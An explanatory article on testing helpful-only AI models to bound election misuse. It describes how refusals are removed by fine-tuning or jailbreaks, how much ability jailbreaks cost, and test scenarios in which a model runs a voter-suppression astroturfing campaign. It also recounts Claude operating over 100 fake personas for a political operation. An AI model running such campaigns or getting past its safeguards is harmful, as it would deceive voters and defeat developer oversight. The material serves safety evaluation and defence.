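# Testing AI models with safeguards removed to bound election misuse

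## Why developers test a model with its safeguards removed

Developers of AI models sometimes test a version of a model that does not refuse harmful requests, to estimate the most that a misuser could get from it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a test in which it placed a new Claude model in a simulated social media environment. It told the model to run an astroturfing campaign, a centrally run campaign made to look like spontaneous opinion from ordinary people, to lower turnout and enthusiasm for one candidate. The release version of the model refused. A version with less training to refuse attempted the task and scored near the top of the test's scale.

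Both results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one underlying model. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what it did about them. The task in this test is a form of voter suppression, which means deterring or preventing eligible people from voting, here chiefly by deception or discouragement. It is also an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to change public opinion or a political outcome.

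The refusal shows only how the release version responds when someone asks it openly. Anthropic ran the task on the more compliant version to find out what the model could do for someone who had found a way past the refusal.

### What stands between a model and a misuser

Safeguards are everything that stands between a model's abilities and someone who would misuse them. The safeguard inside the model itself is harmlessness training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers train the model further on a mixture of harmless replies to harmful prompts and ordinary help with ordinary prompts. They may also use comparisons between pairs of answers. The mixture matters because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless.

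The other layers sit around the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists several. Every conversation on the Claude.ai website includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. Automated classifiers scan for signs that a user is breaking the rules, and a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* that it warns users it catches misusing its systems and, in extreme cases, suspends them after a human review. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, added a bounty for people who report universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past refusals across many kinds of request.

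Any of these layers can fail. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the company's own mitigations as "limited" and "brittle in some cases". Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging* recounts a political operation in which Claude ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X and decided when each should comment, like or share. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their content went viral. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but only after the operation had got past the earlier layers and reached its audience.

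### Four things a tester can test

A tester can give the same campaign task to four different objects:

- A helpful-only model is a version with training to follow instructions and little or no training to refuse harmful ones.
- A jailbroken model is a safety-trained model whose input has induced it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.
- A fully trained model is the release version, harmlessness training included, without the surrounding product.
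- A deployed system is the fully trained model together with its system prompt, classifiers, monitoring and account enforcement.

A score of zero on the campaign task could mean that the fully trained model cannot run a campaign or that it refuses to. A jailbreak removes only part of this ambiguity, because the score then depends on how well the jailbreak works, and a model that starts refusing halfway through a long task will appear less able than it is. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so a low score is much better evidence of low ability.

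Testing the deployed system is an even worse way to measure a model's ability, because the model under test may not be the one that replies. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead. For biology, the substitute is Claude Opus 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how a similar arrangement caused trouble for independent testers of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored. In one security test of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, Anthropic found that the older model had served 95% of the requests that got a valid response. These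 substitutions concern cybersecurity and biology, not elections, but substitution makes ability hard to measure in any domain.

The labels in system cards do not always match these four objects. In Section 1.4 of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The phrase makes sense only if it refers to the extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity that distinguish Fable from Mythos, because Mythos 5.1 has been through harmlessness training and responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the single-message harmful requests in Anthropic's election test. Mythos 5.1 is therefore a fully trained model when called directly, without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai is closer to a deployed system, and both differ from the helpful-only model that ran the campaign.

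### The bounding argument

The case for testing a helpful-only model has five steps.

1. Safeguards can fail, and a developer cannot be sure beforehand which ones will fail or for whom.
2. A misuser who gets past them is using the same underlying model, so what they obtain depends on what that model can do.
3. Testers can measure that ability on a version that does not refuse.
4. If even that version cannot do the harm, misusers of the same model cannot do it with the model's help either, whether or not the safeguards hold.
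5. If that version can do the harm, safety rests on the safeguards.

Step 4 makes the test attractive because a developer who reaches it no longer has to predict how ingenious jailbreakers will be, since jailbreaking the model would not give them anything dangerous. At step 5, the developer instead needs evidence that the safeguards work, which the ability test cannot provide.

Much depends on step 2, the assumption that harmlessness training changes what a model is willing to do but not what it is able to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers some support, citing evidence that the later stages of training have a relatively shallow effect, including an argument that they merely put a "wrapper" around abilities the model already had. An earlier experiment by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning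 from Human Feedback*, points the same way. Training models to be both helpful and harmless almost never lowered the larger models' test results, though small models did worse on many tests. The tests covered general language, knowledge and coding, so the results bear on political campaigning only by analogy.

The argument would still hold if harmlessness training made a model somewhat worse at running campaigns. The helpful-only version would then overstate what a jailbreaker could get from the release version, which is acceptable because the test is meant to set a ceiling. It would be a problem if the release version were more capable, for instance because the developer improved it after the test, since Step 4 would then rest on a weaker model's score.

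A high score in step 5 shows only that the model can perform the task as the testers set it. It does not establish uplift, which is how much more a misuser can do with the model than without it, because a well-funded campaign team might do just as well with its own staff. A high score against simulated users also does not show that real voters would stay at home.

### When a test score is a ceiling

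Even when testers have the right version of the model, their score is first of all a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone with better tools or more patience might get more out of it. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out those abilities through tools, instructions, training and repeated attempts.

Let C be the model's full ability at the task, meaning the best score that anyone could get from it. Let T be the score that the testers record. Let M be the best score that a specified misuser would get if the safeguards failed; this is the model's worst-case capability with respect to that misuser. Leaving aside lucky runs and marking errors, T cannot exceed C, and neither can M. Those two facts do not settle which of T and M is larger. For the test score to serve as a ceiling on misuse, the following has to hold:

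M ≤ T ≤ C

The right-hand part is true by definition, but the left-hand part holds only if the testers got at least as much out of the model as the misuser would.

In a hypothetical example, campaigns are scored from 0 to 100 and become dangerous at 60. The testers record T = 45, so the developer concludes that the model falls short of the danger threshold. A casual misuser who spends a weekend on the project gets M = 35, which is below 45, so the conclusion holds. A second misuser works for two months, rewrites the instructions many times, builds better tools for the model, and gets M = 65. If C is 70, the testers' 45 is still a correct lower bound on the model's ability. But it is 20 points too low as an upper bound on misuse, and the second campaign passes the danger threshold that the developer believed the model couldn't reach.

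A developer can allow for this by adding a margin. If it has good reason to think that none of the misusers it is considering would beat the testers by more than d points, then M ≤ T + d. With d = 10, the ceiling in the invented case is 55, which is still under the line. With d = 20, it is 65, which is over the line, so the result is no longer reassuring. The test does not measure d, so the developer has to justify it with a separate argument about who the misusers are and how hard the testers tried.

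That argument is unnecessary when the score is high. If the testers had recorded T = 75, they would have shown that C is above 60, even with poor methods. Weak elicitation therefore most undermines low scores, which are the reassuring results that step 4 relies on.

This problem arose with GPT-4. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, early access to several versions to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at the task. But according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI therefore treated the finding as preliminary and wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before a reliable judgement was possible.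 In the terms above, ARC had measured T only for earlier versions and had no good estimate of d.

### From training research to system cards

Helpful-only models came out of research on how to train assistants. Bai and colleagues, working at Anthropic, collected two sets of human judgements. For one set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers used these choices to train preference models to score replies, then used the scores as rewards for the assistant. Because the two sets were separate, they could train an assistant only for helpfulness. That assistant was "far easier to red-team", meaning easier to provoke into harmful output.

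*Constitutional AI*, which followed in December 2022, started with such a model. Its researchers first trained an assistant on helpfulness judgements alone, then tried to make it harmless using feedback from an AI system in place of human labels. Neither project used the helpful-only model mainly to estimate the maximum potential for misuse.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 came closer to that. Its 2023 system card compares "GPT-4-early", which was trained to follow instructions, with "GPT-4-launch", which was trained further for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the card discusses risks, it often describes the early version, because that version shows the risks with minimal safety measures in place. More than 50 outside experts took part in the wider testing. OpenAI left the base model, which had only learned to predict text, out of the comparison because the experts found it hard to use effectively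 to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. Even a model with no training to refuse is a poor test subject if testers can't get it to work on the task.

Influence operations were among the risks OpenAI examined. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes from the experts' tests that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially when working with a human editor, though its factual errors made it less useful where reliability mattered. The experts judged text and plans that the model produced on request, but did not have it run a campaign.

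Anthropic's early election tests examined Claude's safeguards. From 2023, its testers sent Claude prompts that broke the company's rules, including requests for information about voter suppression tactics, and looked at how it responded. In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. It ran that test with and without safeguards.

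The pairing has since become routine in the company's system cards. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports Anthropic's findings on a helpful-only version and says the fully trained model continued to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports using a helpful-only version again for the influence test. According to Section 1.4 of the Fable 5.1 card, results come from the final release versions unless the card specifies otherwise, and a helpful-only version is one of several that exist during training. Outside evaluators may also receive a version with harmlessness training, one without, or both, and Anthropic says their findings inform its launch decisions.

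The same card describes the helpful-only version in Section 1.4 as one that "does not include any safeguards", but in the section on influence campaigns as a variant with "reduced harmlessness training". The difference matters for the inequality because, if the variant retains some tendency to refuse, it may hold back on parts of the task, and T will then understate what a misuser could get from a version without that tendency.

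## Setting the threat and the threshold for election misuse

Before testers give a campaign task to a helpful-only model, they have to specify who the misuser is, how that person gets access to the model and what harm they want to do. Without these details, a score can't bound what a misuser would achieve. The testers also need a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer would act differently. They should set it before they see the scores, because a developer who sets it afterwards can put it just above its own model's score.

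### Who the misuser is

The least equipped misuser is one person with a little money. Just before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them to save their votes for the general election. A political operative later admitted to commissioning them. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), the fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. To run a long social media campaign, someone working alone would need the model to do the planning and most of the writing.

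A hired firm already has staff who can plan a campaign and run accounts, so it would use a model mainly to do more with fewer people. A state has even more money and time. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites findings by the Senate Intelligence Committee and Oxford researchers that Russia tried to lower Black turnout in the 2016 US election. The campaign stoked racial tension on social media, promoted fake voting procedures and urged a boycott. Earlier operations of this kind often posted duplicate messages with mistranslations and misused idioms. A state might therefore gain more from a model's ability to write fluent, varied text that is harder to detect than from its help with planning.

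The choice of misuser determines how hard the testers have to try. Two engineers working for a week might get as much from the model as any lone operative could, but far less than a state could. The margin d would then be close to zero for the operative and large for the state.

A useful description of a misuser therefore includes people, time and money. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes outsiders who might try to steal a model as a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million. An equally concrete description of an election misuser would let an outside reviewer judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

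### What access the misuser has

Someone with an ordinary account faces every safeguard, from the model's harmlessness training to the risk of a ban. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train a copy of the model further on their own examples, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. The developer still hosts that copy, so it can screen the examples, monitor use and close the account. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights (its learned numbers) runs the model on their own computers, where the developer can't screen training examples, monitor use or cut off access.

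If a developer offers fine-tuning but tests only the original model, some of its customers will use models it has not tested. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

For downloadable weights, a test without safeguards comes close to a test of the deployed product. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans stay on its own servers, and the user can delete any system prompt. Harmlessness training is part of the weights, but someone who has them can try to train it away, leaving roughly the model that a helpful-only test measures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for guarding weights, since releasing them may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with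 it.

The developer's helpful-only version doesn't exactly match the model a misuser would have. Removing refusals takes some skill and computing power, which a lone operative may lack until someone else shares a modified copy. A capable misuser can also add abilities to the model. The Brennan Center warns that well-resourced groups could train models on influence techniques, and the helpful-only version might score lower than theirs without that training. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so its margin has to allow for tools and methods that don't exist yet.

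Publishing a model's weights also limits how a developer can respond to a bad test result. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can still argue that its safeguards will hold. But people who download the weights can remove those safeguards, and the developer has few other protections, so its main decision is whether to publish the weights at all. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can remove its safeguards too.

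### Which election harm

Deceptive voter suppression is much older than language models. The Brennan Center describes at least 25 years of deceptions meant to keep minority citizens from voting, first through flyers, then through automated calls and targeted posts online. These efforts have taken several forms, which require different abilities.

Some election misuse gives voters false information about how, when or where to vote. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, automated calls told people that voting would take place the next day. An influencer shared a fake advertisement, made to look like it came from Hillary Clinton's campaign, that urged Black voters to avoid the line and vote from home. One false sentence can be enough, so the misuser needs a way to reach voters more than they need help with writing.

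Other campaigns discourage particular groups from voting. In 2018 and 2020, operatives spread false claims in online Latino communities that immigration officers were patrolling polling places. Other campaigns have exploited doubts about whether voting makes a difference. Such targeting takes some knowledge of the audience, since a message that frightens one group may not affect another.

In a fake grassroots campaign, the messages discouraging people from voting seem to come from their own side. The Brennan Center describes operators who adopted false identities matching the race of their targets, then urged those targets to boycott the election. Keeping up many such personas for weeks takes a lot of labour, so a model that can work on its own might make a large difference.

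Attacks on voting systems, such as breaking into a registration database, require very different skills. Developers test those skills separately, and the AI Office's Code lists cyber offence as a risk distinct from manipulation. Some voter suppression targets registrations without hacking. In Georgia, a handful of activists challenged close to 100,000 registrations, and a tool called EagleAI now helps people prepare such challenges in a few clicks. Neither a campaign test nor a hacking test would measure a model's ability to help with these challenges.

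Anthropic's campaign test covers only part of this range. Its voter-suppression scenario covers fake grassroots activity and discouraging people from voting. A second scenario, on domestic polarization, has the model find demographic divisions and inflame them with culturally tailored messages. It tests targeting more directly but isn't about voting. Neither description mentions false polling dates or places, although a model might use them. The test also excludes cloned voices like the one in New Hampshire, because Claude produces only text. A low score would therefore be reassuring about sustained campaigns on social media, but not about election misuse in general.

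### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic sets its thresholds for manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document in which it explains how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code. Section 5.1.3 of the Fable 5.1 card gives two tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign of a kind that would ordinarily take several sophisticated actors.
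- **Tier 2:** The model can run deceptive influence operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also show interpersonal abilities, such as building relationships and exploiting trust on its own, and be able to manipulate someone's beliefs over the long term without that person's awareness.

A model could reach Tier 1 by doing most of the routine work behind a campaign, even if the campaign changed nobody's mind. Tier 2 also requires the ability to win people's trust, so a model that ran a whole campaign with almost no supervision would still fall short without it. This ability is much harder to test in a simulation, which contributed to Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to call its Tier 2 result inconclusive.

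The percentages are less precise than they look, because the card gives no method for counting steps or measuring oversight. Two careful testers could therefore place the same model in different tiers. If a campaign has 20 infrastructure steps and a model automates 11, that is 55%, enough for Tier 1, even if the nine steps left to people are the hardest and take most of the time. If a manager spends five hours on a campaign that takes 100 hours in all, human oversight is 5% by time, but the manager may have made every important decision.

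When Anthropic introduced this framework in December 2025, its list of covered risks did not include manipulation. The company's page on its voluntary commitments now lists it alongside cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The same page shows that manipulation is not among the thresholds of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company reserves for catastrophes. Anthropic therefore tests for election misuse under the framework it wrote to comply with regulation.

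### What the EU, Google and OpenAI say about manipulation

Developers who sign the EU's Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The AI Office's text defines it as making possible "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition adds that such abilities could undermine democratic processes, but it doesn't mention voter suppression. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) argued that the wording was too abstract to act on and that the Code should name concrete threats to elections, including vote suppression.

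The Code lets developers choose their own thresholds, but signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's two tiers have this form. If one of its models clearly passed Tier 2, Anthropic would need to define a third.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. Testers must be at least as able as the relevant misusers to draw out what the model can do, so in effect T must be no lower than M. They must also test the model with the tools and in the setting that people are likely to use. Developers must give their testing teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things. This margin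 serves the same purpose as d, though the Code gives no number for it.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, called a "Critical Capability Level", in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of Google's framework keeps it as "exploratory". A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected.

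A model could pass Anthropic's Tier 1 and remain well below Google's threshold, for example by running hundreds of fake accounts that nobody finds convincing. A very persuasive chatbot that couldn't manage a campaign might reach Google's threshold but not Tier 1. A simulated social network can show how much of a campaign a model automates, but testing for Google's threshold requires evidence about people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

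OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also leaves persuasion off its second list, which covers risks that need more research before the company can track them.

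### Does election misuse belong among severe risks?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a way to concentrate on fewer dangers, with a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". On persuasion, OpenAI first pointed out that it already bans using its products to manipulate political views and builds safeguards to support the ban. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

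The new framework also makes it hard for election misuse to qualify as a tracked risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A stolen election could lead to either, but only through a long chain of later events. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new" compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy.

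Voter suppression fits some of these criteria better than others. It is difficult to measure, because scores against simulated voters may not match real effects. Suppression campaigns are not new, but OpenAI's test also considers whether the same actor could have achieved the outcome at the same scale and cost. One person running hundreds of convincing personas for a few dollars might therefore count as new. Suppression also fits the remedy criterion, because nobody can cast a missed vote after the polls have closed.

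Organizations outside OpenAI also give reasons for doubt. The Brennan Center, which takes the threat seriously, says there is only limited evidence that foreign operations have changed the outcome of recent American elections. It also expects partisanship and people's existing beliefs to limit what AI persuasion can do. Google tracks manipulation but argues against very costly security for models that reach its threshold, because the harm would unfold more slowly and society has ways to defend itself. The security level it recommends is designed mainly to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

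The opposing argument is that even a small effect can matter at scale. If a campaign reached two million of a candidate's supporters and kept one in a thousand at home, the candidate would lose 2,000 votes. That would not change the result of most national elections, but in a close one it could decide who governs. The harm therefore depends on the margin as well as the model, and testers can't know the margin in advance. The EU's definition also refers to influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which society would find harder to defend itself against in the way Google expects.

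The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to OpenAI's decision on more general grounds. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers one can already describe in detail, and he valued the first framework partly because it included persuasion when other labs' frameworks did not. His point is strongest when applied to testing, because a developer can hardly know that a model's persuasive ability is harmless if it has stopped measuring it.

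Much of this disagreement is about what should count as severe. If severe harm means mass death or enormous financial loss, election misuse probably doesn't belong on the list. If severe harm includes damage to a country's ability to choose its government, there is a good case for including election misuse, even though the evidence of past effects is weak. OpenAI's ban on political manipulation is useful under either definition, but it is a safeguard, so it can't replace a capability test.

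### Why uplift needs a baseline

Whichever definition a developer adopts, measuring uplift means comparing the raw score with a baseline, which is what the same misuser would achieve without the model, given the same time and money. The baseline has to include existing software and human labour, because people ran suppression campaigns with both long before they had language models.

On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, campaigns become dangerous at 60. A lone operative scores 10 unaided and 62 with the model, so the uplift is 52 points and makes the campaign dangerous. A hired firm scores 65 unaided and 70 with the model. Its campaign is the more dangerous of the two, but it was already past the threshold, and the model added only 5 points. A test that recorded only the assisted scores would make the firm look like the main reason to worry about the model.

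A model can also make a campaign cheaper without improving its quality. If the firm used the model to produce the same campaign with four people instead of 20, its score would stay at 65 and the uplift would appear to be zero, even though the original 20 people could now run five such campaigns. A baseline therefore needs to record cost as well as results.

Some developers build such a comparison into their rules or research. In its misuse thresholds, Google defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2026) describes manipulation experiments that randomly assign some participants to a baseline group without AI. Anthropic's Tier 1 contains a rough human baseline, since it refers to campaigns that normally require several sophisticated actors. But the results in the Fable 5.1 card compare Claude models only with one another. They include no score for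 a human team given the same task, so they can't show how much a firm or a state would gain.

The choice of baseline can also hide a risk. Suppose each new model adds 6 points over the best one already available. No release looks alarming when compared with its predecessor, but after five releases misusers are 30 points better off. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or a world without generative AI, would show the whole increase. A moving baseline measures only the difference one more release would make. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk.

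## Obtaining a model that does not refuse

After describing the misuser, testers need a model that will attempt the task. They can use a helpful-only version from the developer, fine-tune a finished model until it complies, or jailbreak it. Each method represents a different kind of misuser and can change how well the model works, so the same campaign task may produce three different scores.

### Helpful-only versions

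When a model runs only on the developer's servers, nobody else has the weights needed to make a helpful-only version. The developer can leave harmlessness examples out of the later stages of training, as Anthropic did in its early research on assistants, or take a model that already refuses and train it to stop. The added cost should be small compared with the cost of building the model, since the developer already has the data, hardware and staff. Outsiders can use the resulting model only if the developer lets them.

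Using a helpful-only version of a model, which does not refuse harmful requests, interferes least with the model's ability. Testers can state the task plainly, with nothing in the input to distract the model, and spend their effort on tools and instructions. This simulates a misuser who has bypassed every safeguard without making the model less capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, to simulate such a misuser. They treated its scores as an upper bound on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful job into requests that each looked safe.

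### Fine-tuning a finished model

Anyone with a model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service can train the model not to refuse, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from one of OpenAI's open models, it refused almost none of their unsafe prompts and kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Less careful training could damage a model, so testers who fine-tune one have to check its general ability before and after.

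Fine-tuning can also add ability, which jailbreaking does not. A misuser with money and expertise can train the model on examples from the field in which they mean to misuse it. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to imitate anyone from a lone operative with a downloaded copy to a state that builds its own specialised version. The cost ranges from almost nothing to millions of dollars.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

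Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to estimate the worst an adversary could do with them. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the release version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI team objected that this tests the wrong model, because a determined adversary will alter the one they download.

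The team imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. Playing that role, they made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, using practice problems from each field and tools such as a web browser.

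OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The open models represented what misusers could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it was probably below that level too.

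On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training removed its refusals, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

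The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, and more hacking practice did not fix these.

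These results give a rough idea of the margin d between testers and misusers. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing, both of which a helpful-only test with good tools would include. In cybersecurity, training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts might add more. The team estimated that 367 attempts would raise the success rate on professional challenges to 75%, though needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

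OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to its decision to release the models. Parts of the comparison were cautious because they could make rival open models look weaker and the contribution of gpt-oss look larger. The team did not retrain the rivals, and on one test it used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from models that refused. However, the team acknowledged that its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a real adversary might get further than it did.

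The study covered biology and cybersecurity, not elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks four months earlier, and the team studied only risks still on the list. The study's finding that refusals are easy to remove probably applies to election misuse too, because the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its findings about ability don't apply, since a score on laboratory protocols doesn't predict how well a model would run hundreds of fake accounts.

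### Jailbreaking and lost ability

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a hosted model. Copying a published method takes almost no effort, but finding a new one may take weeks, and the developer may close the account in the meantime. Jailbreaking therefore approximates what an ordinary customer can do without the model's weights or special access. But a jailbreak works through the model's input, and an elaborate one can make the model worse at the task.

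StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark for measuring this loss. It graded jailbroken answers on how specific and convincing they were. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published jailbreaks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to harmless requests. Souly's team also applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions and found that performance fell. One weakness of the benchmark was that an AI model graded the harmful answers and might have misjudged whether dangerous advice was correct.

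Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided that problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse to answer questions about mathematics or biology, either by instructing them to refuse, by fine-tuning them, or by rewording arithmetic problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs. Then they jailbroke the models and counted correct answers, leaving out any remaining refusals. If B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and J is its accuracy when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

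tax = (B − J) / B

Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested, originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak, in which a second model kept rewriting the request, reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning and filling the input with examples of compliance both largely preserved accuracy. How often a method got an answer had no clear relation to the answer's quality. Some methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, yet its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

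Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, working at Anthropic with newer models, found that more capable models lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions, asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each combination of jailbreak and question set. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. About two-thirds of that loss came from the questions on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it fell by about five points or less.

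The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. Of the 28 methods in the Anthropic study, 19 disguised the text with a code, and stronger models were better at decoding it. The largest losses in the earlier study came from having another model rewrite the request. If the rewriting muddles the question, even a more capable model may be unable to recover the original. The Anthropic study is therefore good evidence that stronger models handle disguised text better, but weaker evidence that they handle every kind of jailbreak better.

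A campaign also differs from a multiple-choice question because the model has to act over many steps. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied nine jailbreaks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 while it worked through long biology tasks with tools and assistant agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With one, its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%, and individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. Since a helpful-only model has little tendency to refuse, the jailbreaks themselves probably caused most of the loss. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks by Andriushchenko and colleagues, had found little loss, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that it tested only one jailbreak.

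A jailbroken model might therefore run a campaign much less well than a helpful-only one, but developers shouldn't rely on that. The team that reported the 40% figure had adapted its methods to long tasks without much refinement, and expected that a more sophisticated adversary might preserve more ability. On the question sets, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe. Developers who test a helpful-only model follow that advice, because they assume no loss.

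### What a jailbreak attempt can prove

When a tester uses a jailbreak and the campaign fails, the jailbreak may have stopped working, or it may have made the model worse at the task. The model may also lack the ability, but the failure alone is little evidence for that over the other two explanations.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, one jailbreak got past a model's ban on biology questions less than 20% of the time, but the answers it did produce were nearly as good as the original model's. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would have scored the model below 20%, even though it could answer 79% of the questions. Nikolić and colleagues could see the difference only because they knew how the model performed without the ban. For a genuinely harmful task, testers need a helpful-only version of the model to measure that performance.

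A successful jailbreak is far more informative. It shows that the model can perform at least as well as it did in that attempt, and that the active safeguards failed. If the tester attacked a fully trained model without a classifier running, only the model's harmlessness training failed, and a classifier might still have stopped a real customer. A high score from a helpful-only model shows only that the model can do the task.

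### Why Mythos is not a helpful-only model

Mythos models keep their harmlessness training even when Anthropic loosens the biology and cybersecurity filters for vetted customers, because those filters sit outside the weights. Mythos models are therefore different from helpful-only models, though Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" makes the two easy to confuse.

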